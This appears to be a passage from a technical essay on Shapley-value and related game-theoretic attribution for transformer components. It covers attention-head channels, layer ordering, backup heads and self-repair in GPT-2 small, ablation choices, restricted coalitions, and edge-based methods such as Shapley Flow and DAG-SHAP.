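In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) divide credit inside a single head, treating its query, key and value channels as the players. The head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Queries and keys together determine which tokens the head attends to, and values determine what information it copies from them.

The game compares an original prompt with an altered one that has a different correct answer. Channels in the coalition use their activations from the original prompt, and the others use theirs from the altered prompt. A coalition's worth depends on how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers. Three players form only eight coalitions, so Saurez and colleagues can compute the Shapley value exactly.

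GPT-2 small was tested on sentences such as "Mary and Bob went to the store, and Bob gave a bottle to", which it should complete with "Mary". Heads that copy the right name to the output got most of their credit through the query, while heads that steer the model away from the repeated name got most of theirs through the key.

Saurez and colleagues use the Shapley value to avoid choosing the channels' weights arbitrarily. But no two of the three channels do the same job, so exchanging them isn't justified, and the remaining axioms leave five parameters free, one for each pair of channels and two for all three together. The Shapley value fixes all five by assuming full symmetry, so the weights still depend on a choice.

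Grouping a head's query, key and value channels can change their attributions. Suppose a head contributes 1 if all three channels carry the original information and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each channel 1/3. But queries and keys jointly decide where the head attends, so a user might reasonably put them in one block. The Owen value then gives 1/4 each to the query and key and 1/2 to the value channel, which makes the value channel look twice as important as either of the others.

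The eight worths are also enough to find the range of each channel's credit over all random-order values, without running the model again.

### Should early and late heads be treated alike?

Suppose an early head finds a name and a late head copies it to the output, so the two are worth 1 together and each worth 0 alone.

| Order in which the heads arrive | Early head | Late head |
|---|---|---|
| First layer to last | 0 | 1 |
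| Last layer to first | 1 | 0 |
| Both orders equally likely (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it does not depend on which layer a component is in. If two heads in different layers contribute nothing without each other, there is no obvious reason to give one more credit. Ghorbani and Zou likewise require equal credit for neurons with the same marginal contributions, whichever layers they are in.

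Ghorbani and Zou also reject scoring each layer separately, because that would miss interactions between layers. This is a good reason to put all the layers in one game, but all three rules in the table use that same game, so it doesn't support splitting the layers' joint dividends equally.

The objection to neutrality is that a head's depth is relevant information. An early head can affect a late head's input but not the reverse, much as a cause affects its effect. The results for Mixtral suggest that components at different depths also do different kinds of work. In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them, while in later layers, tasks from different domains relied on different experts.

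Dixit and colleagues found this pattern with the Shapley value, so symmetry did not hide it, but the size of each layer's credit still depends on the attribution rule. Ghorbani and Zou note that a network with most of its filters removed performs at or near zero. If Mixtral behaves the same way, adding its layers from first to last would give the early experts almost no credit, including the one that seemed so important.

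As with the ordered classes in the census example, ordering the layers by depth would make the answer unique if the rule also treated the heads within each layer alike. But the architecture does not determine whether to start from the first layer or the last. Starting from the first measures what each layer adds to the layers before it, while starting from the last measures what it adds when all the later layers are already working.

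Neutrality does not lead to a single rule either. Someone who is neutral between blocks (here the layers) but not between individual players can use the Owen value instead, as in the Security Council example.

Full symmetry is therefore a convention, and how much that matters depends on how the attribution is used. A researcher looking for heads to prune can test the ranking by removing them. A claim about how much of a computation happens in early layers has no comparable test, so anyone making it should report the layer totals under both depth orders as well as the Shapley value. All three rules need the same number of model runs per sampled order.

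### Different players make a different game

The choice of players comes before all these choices, and it can change the credits even when every quasi-value agrees. Suppose a head's value for some token consists of two numbers, 4 and 2, and the head outputs their sum. If these two numbers are the players, they get credits of 4 and 2. The same head could instead store the sum and the difference, 6 and 2, with its output weights adjusted to use only the sum. Its output is still 6, but now the first number gets a credit of 6 and the second gets 0. Both games are additive, so every quasi-value gives these same credits.

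*Interfaces and Modules* describes how any invertible change of coordinates for an attention head's values, or for its queries and keys, leaves the head's function unchanged if the matching weights change with it. A complete head is therefore a better-defined player than one of its coordinates.

The case for treating neurons as individual players is stronger than for the coordinates of a head, because the network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Relabelling neurons is compatible with that step, but mixing their activations generally is not. But the information a researcher cares about may be spread over many neurons. Saurez and colleagues, for example, assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of activations. Removing a direction is a different intervention from removing any one neuron, so it defines a different game.

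*All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses whole transformer layers, rather than heads, as players to decide how to compress a language model. An absent layer still runs, but with a smaller internal width, and a coalition's worth depends on how well the model predicts text. A layer's credit therefore measures the benefit of keeping its full width, so it can be low even if the model would fail without the layer.

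## Why model components are not independent players

Once a researcher has chosen the components and the ablation method, v(S) is defined for every coalition, and Shapley's theorem applies just as it does to input features. The credits are harder to interpret because ablating an early attention head changes the inputs, and therefore the outputs, of every later component, whereas replacing one input feature with a baseline value leaves the other features unchanged. A head's marginal contribution is therefore the difference in value between two altered models, and it may not match what the head does in the intact model.

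### A primary component and a dormant backup

Suppose a network has a primary component that supplies the right answer and a backup that supplies it only when the primary is missing. Each component alone has a worth of 1, and so does the pair. The dividends are 1 for each component and −1 for the pair.

| Measure | Primary | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds to the output of the intact network | 1 | 0 |
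| Damage from removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it after the other | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley credit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The primary and backup components receive equal Shapley values, although only the primary performs the task in the intact network. The backup's credit comes entirely from orderings in which it comes before the primary.

Dropping symmetry does not solve this, because the game lacks the necessary information. Let q be 1 if the first component is present and 0 otherwise, and let a be the same for the second. If the first writes q and the second writes (1 − q)·a, the output is

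q + (1 − q)·a = q + a − q·a.

In another network, the second component writes a and the first writes (1 − a)·q. The output formula is the same, so the game is too, but the primary and the backup have swapped roles. Any rule that calculates credits from v alone must give the same answer for both networks. A random-order value that always puts the primary first gives the primary the full 1, but the user has to know which component is the primary before choosing that order.

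A researcher could instead change the game by freezing outputs, so that every component still present contributes what it wrote in the intact network. The primary is then worth 1 and the backup 0, the game is additive, and every quasi-value gives credits of 1 and 0. But freezing hides indirect effects. In the earlier example of a head that finds a name and a later head that copies it, the frozen copying head would still produce the name after the researcher removed the head that found it, so the copying head would get all the credit.

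### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It is well documented in GPT-2 small when the model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and Bob. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct name and the other name. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name, yet removing all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up much of the loss, and their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

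The name mover heads and backup heads in GPT-2 are only partly redundant. Removing them together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This ratio would be 1 in an additive game and infinite in the two-component game above, where removing either component alone does no damage.

To check that the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

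They also proposed a way to find unidentified backups. For each head, they measured the effect of ablating it in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
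| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the comparison | 0.758 |
| Best attribution method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Growth in effect after removing three other heads of similar importance | 0.40 |

The last row suggests that the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general. The top of the list can still contain errors despite the high AUC. Only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups, and the ranking's average precision, which gives more weight to the top places, was 0.557. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

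Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on the intact model can miss a backup completely. In the formula q + (1 − q)·a, q represents the primary component and a is the backup's activation. Both are 1 in the intact model, so neither a small change in a nor ablating the backup affects the output. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 matches the backup on all three measurements (activation, effect of a small change and effect of ablation), so any score calculated from them must rate the two equally. Removing the primary distinguishes them, because ablating the backup then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

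The formula is symmetric in q and a, so the primary has the same record. The Shapley value improves on the intact-model scores by giving the irrelevant component 0 and the other two 1/2 each, but it cannot be used to distinguish the primary from the backup. The growth score cannot be used for this either, because the researcher must name the primary first. If the researcher named the backup instead, the method would identify the primary as the backup.

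The method is closely related to dividends. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the components already removed. In the two-component game this change is 1, while the pair's dividend is −1. The sign is reversed because the calculation starts from the full network and removes components.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found some repair after ablating many of the heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly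 between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

### Compensation that exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the compensating units already counteract the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when something breaks, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

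Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength. If m is the midpoint of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's, they set the activation to

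m − (λ/2)·Δ.

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict at different doses, and fitted a straight line to each:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

Here own_r is the part of unit r's contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ_r is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, since it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

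If a unit responded only to a failure, its contribution would not follow a straight line. It would stay at its resting level until the signal dropped far enough, and then jump. The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, predicted the contributions at 1/2 and −1/2 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not rule out other smooth curves, since both test doses lie between the fitted ones.

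The result is limited to one task and one position in the text, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outputs favour or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. They also tested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

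The two accounts conflict less than their wording makes it seem. In Gong and colleagues' formula, the backup contributes (1 − q)·a, which decreases linearly in q. Their measurements also fit a gradual response, since the backups in GPT-2 were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation and responded more as the researchers removed more of the name movers. A backup can have a negative slope and still contribute positively in the intact model, because own_r can outweigh γ_r.

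A coalition either includes the primary (q = 1) or excludes it (q = 0), so v is defined only at those two values of q. A backup that responds gradually and one that switches on when q falls below 1/2 have the same worths at both values, and therefore the same Shapley credits. Distinguishing them requires measurements at intermediate values of q.

### Each kind of ablation defines a different game

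Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows why the choice of ablation matters. Setting a core neuron's activation to a value c amounts to a dose of 2(m − c)/Δ. If the activation is 3 on the original statement and 1 on its partner, then m is 2, Δ is −2 and the dose is c − 2.

| Ablation | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Average over a dataset, if that average is 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
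| Resampled from another input, where the activation is 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

None of these ablations simply deletes the signal, which would require a dose of 0. Zero ablation here moves the activation well past its value on the opposite statement. A counterweight with own_r = 0 and γ_r = −1 would oppose the verdict by 0.5 after average ablation and support it by 0.5 after this resampling.

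Ties can appear or disappear in the same way. Suppose the model adds the outputs of two heads. Both output 3 on the current prompt, but over many prompts the first averages 3 and the second averages 1. The heads tie under zero ablation, where both contribute 3, but not under average ablation, where they contribute 0 and 2. The equal-treatment axiom requires equal credit only in the first game, even though the model and prompt are the same in both. Relabelling heads within a layer is still justified, as long as the replacement values move with the heads.

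Rushing and Nanda found that components also interact through LayerNorm, a step that divides the model's running total of component outputs by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and amplifies what remains. They examined one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under average ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. In the zero-ablation game on those tokens, the head's marginal contribution to the full coalition is negative.

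Rescaling by LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, but Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. Gong and colleagues' method found the backup heads in GPT-2 more reliably when they held LayerNorm's divisors fixed, reaching an AUC of 0.983. These heads are therefore not an artefact of rescaling, although other apparent repairs may be.

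### Leaving out coalitions that cannot form

If the backup never acts without the primary in the intact network, one response is to remove the coalition {backup} from the game. Only one arrival order then remains, and it gives the primary 1 and the backup 0. Game theorists have studied such restrictions in several forms:

- Faigle and Kern's *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (1992) admits the coalitions that respect a given order among the players.
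- Hellman and Peretz (2018), in *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, admit any list of coalitions that includes the empty one and the full one.
- Martino (2020), in *Probabilistic Values for Simplicial Complexes*, assumes that every subset of an admissible coalition is also admissible.

| Admissible coalitions | Does a value exist? | When is it unique? |
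|---|---|---|
| Those that respect an order among players | Always | With a stronger symmetry axiom |
| Any list | Only if steps of one player connect the empty coalition to the full one | Not in general |
| Connected parts of a network of players | Always, if the whole network is connected | Only if all players are linked to each other or they form a single ring |
| All subsets of admissible coalitions | A Shapley-like formula always exists | With enough symmetry and a different efficiency condition |

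The null-player axiom becomes much stronger when the order in which players can join is restricted. If the head that finds a name must join before the head that copies it, the finding head can join only the empty coalition, where it adds nothing. It therefore counts as a null player and gets no credit, even though the same restriction credits the primary correctly.

Several players can still share a dividend if none of them has to precede another. Faigle and Kern divide it using an axiom called hierarchical strength, which van den Brink and Dietz describe in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*. In a unanimity game, each coalition member's share is proportional to the number of admissible orders in which it arrives last among the members. This is the same as making all admissible orders equally likely, the first of the four procedures in the admissions example.

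Ordinary symmetry would not be enough to single out Faigle and Kern's rule. In *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022) study games whose players are sets of input variables, where each set must come after its subsets. They construct a different rule that divides dividends in proportion to the players' rank in this order. It is also linear, efficient and symmetric, and it gives null players nothing. It can give a player negative credit even when adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, though the smallest example has 16 players and 168 admissible coalitions.

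If the 144 heads of GPT-2 small are added layer by layer, from first to last as in the earlier order, ordinary symmetry within each layer is enough to make the attribution unique. This order allows 49,141 coalitions, compared with about 2.2 × 10^43 without it.

The existence condition in Hellman and Peretz's theorem means that experiments that remove only whole blocks of heads cannot support credits for individual heads under these axioms. Suppose a researcher removes four heads only in fixed pairs, so that the admissible coalitions are the empty one, {1,2}, {3,4} and all four. No head ever joins or leaves alone, so no head has a marginal contribution, and every head counts as a null player. The null-player axiom then gives each head zero, which contradicts efficiency if the full model has a non-zero worth.

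Leaving out coalitions can also restore uniqueness. In the earlier ring of four features with rotations and reflections, the middle feature of a triple could receive any share from 1/4 to 1/2 under a random-order value. If features must instead arrive in an order that keeps the coalition connected at every step, the middle feature can arrive after both its neighbours only if it is the last of all four. Each feature is last with probability 1/4, so the middle feature gets 1/4 and the other two get 3/8 each. Hellman and Peretz prove that such a value is unique if and only if the network is a ring or every player is linked to every other.

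Their values can also look strange for a component that everything depends on. Suppose a hub connects four other players, the outer players have no direct links, and a majority of the five is worth 1. The hub must arrive first or second, because the outer players cannot form a coalition without it. The third player to arrive completes the majority and gets the credit, so the hub gets 0 and each outer player gets 1/4.

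Leaving an impossible coalition out is better than setting its worth to zero, because zero is an arbitrary number and affects the credits. In the primary-and-backup game, setting the worth of {backup} to zero gives the expected credits of 1 for the primary and 0 for the backup. But if the backup also adds 1 by an unrelated route, the primary alone is still worth 1 and the two together are worth 2. Keeping the worth of {backup} at zero then gives Shapley credits of 1.5 for the primary and 0.5 for the backup, so the primary gets credit for half of what the backup added. Leaving {backup} out gives each component a credit of 1.

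Martino's assumption, that forbidding a coalition also forbids every larger one, fits neural networks when the coalitions are sets of *removed* components. If a network remains meaningful after losing ten heads, it should also remain meaningful after losing any five of those ten. Held and Yang's decision to stop removing heads once fewer than half remained follows similar reasoning. The assumption does not fit sets of components that are present, because forbidding any such set would also forbid the intact network, the one coalition that researchers can trust.

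Martino's formula averages a player's contributions to admissible coalitions of each size, and then averages over the sizes. The axioms determine this formula uniquely only if, for each size, every player can join the same number of coalitions. The efficiency axiom also has to change, because the full coalition may not be admissible. If a researcher may remove up to 72 of 144 heads, the condition on coalition counts holds, and the heads' credits add up to twice the average damage from removing 72 heads.

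Different extensions of the Shapley value can disagree on the same restricted game. Suppose player 1 has a left glove, players 2 and 3 each have a right glove, a pair is worth 1, and player 2 cannot form a coalition alone. Averaging over the four orders that do not start with player 2 gives credits of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) splits the game into one component game per player and obtains different credits. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) offers a third extension, based on an axiom from a 1951 working paper by Shapley. It applies to lists of coalitions that meet a condition called full span. All these methods reduce to the Shapley value when every coalition is admissible, so agreement in that case does not determine which extension to use.

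### Giving credit to connections

Another approach uses the connections between components as well as the worths. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the edges of a causal graph. Each edge passes one variable's value to the next, and if the edge is removed, the receiving variable keeps using the sender's background value. The method follows every path from the source to the output, one at a time, and credits each change in the output to all the edges on the path that caused it. It then averages over the orders in which it could explore the graph.

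We can apply this to the primary-and-backup network. Let the input x change from 0 to 1, let the primary be P = x and the backup B = x·(1 − P), and let the output be P + B. There are four possible orders. In the two that explore the primary's branch first, the primary raises the output to 1 and nothing else changes it. In the other two, the backup raises the output by 1, the primary's direct connection adds another 1, and its message to the backup takes 1 away. The averages are:

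| Connection | Credit |
|---|---|
| Input to primary | 1/2 |
| Input to backup | 1/2 |
| Primary to backup | −1/2 |
| Primary to output | 1 |
| Backup to output | 0 |

The two connections from the input each get the Shapley credit of 1/2. The two connections to the output get 1 and 0, which is what the components contribute in the intact network. The negative credit on the connection between the components shows that the primary suppresses the backup. Shapley Flow can separate the two roles because it uses the graph, which changes when the components swap roles even though v stays the same.

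Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only rule satisfying versions of linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom together with boundary consistency. A boundary is any cut that separates the source from the output. The credits of the edges that cross it must add up to the total change, and an edge that crosses two boundaries must have the same credit in both. There is no separate symmetry axiom, but if the outcome could depend on the order of the messages, the efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to the equally weighted average over all permitted orders. A user who wanted to give some orders more weight would have to reject that axiom.

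The method also needs a complete causal graph. This is a serious obstacle for input features, but a neural network's architecture provides the graph. But even if we count only the attention heads of GPT-2 small, and let a path pass through at most one head per layer, there are 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths from input to output, and exploring each of them even once would be impractical. Using whole layers as the nodes reduces this to 4,096 paths, but the result then gives no information about individual heads.

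*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each edge as a player in a method called DAG-SHAP. The edges into a variable must arrive before the edges out of it, and a variable's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges. Sun and colleagues describe DAG-SHAP as the only method that satisfies four properties they consider essential, but they support this with a comparison of eight methods, which does not exclude the possibility that other methods satisfy them too.

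In Sun and colleagues' main example, X1 is a random number between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus another such number, and the output is the larger of X1 and X2. For the input (1, 2), symmetric causal Shapley values give X1 a credit of 3/4 and X2 a credit of 5/4, while DAG-SHAP gives them 3/2 and 1/2. Sun and colleagues prefer the DAG-SHAP credits because X1 also influences X2. But the example measures credit from an output of 0, while their own definition measures it from the average output, which is 1. If credit is measured from 1, the symmetric values are 1/4 and 3/4, and DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 each. DAG-SHAP still gives X1 more credit than the symmetric method does, but no longer ranks it above X2.

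DAG-SHAP is also unsuitable for crediting the components of an ordinary network. It gives a variable credit only for variation that does not come from its causes, such as the extra random number in X2. A head has no such variation, because its inputs fully determine its output. Once all its incoming edges carry their final values, fixing its outgoing edges changes nothing, so every head would get zero credit and the network's input would get all of it.
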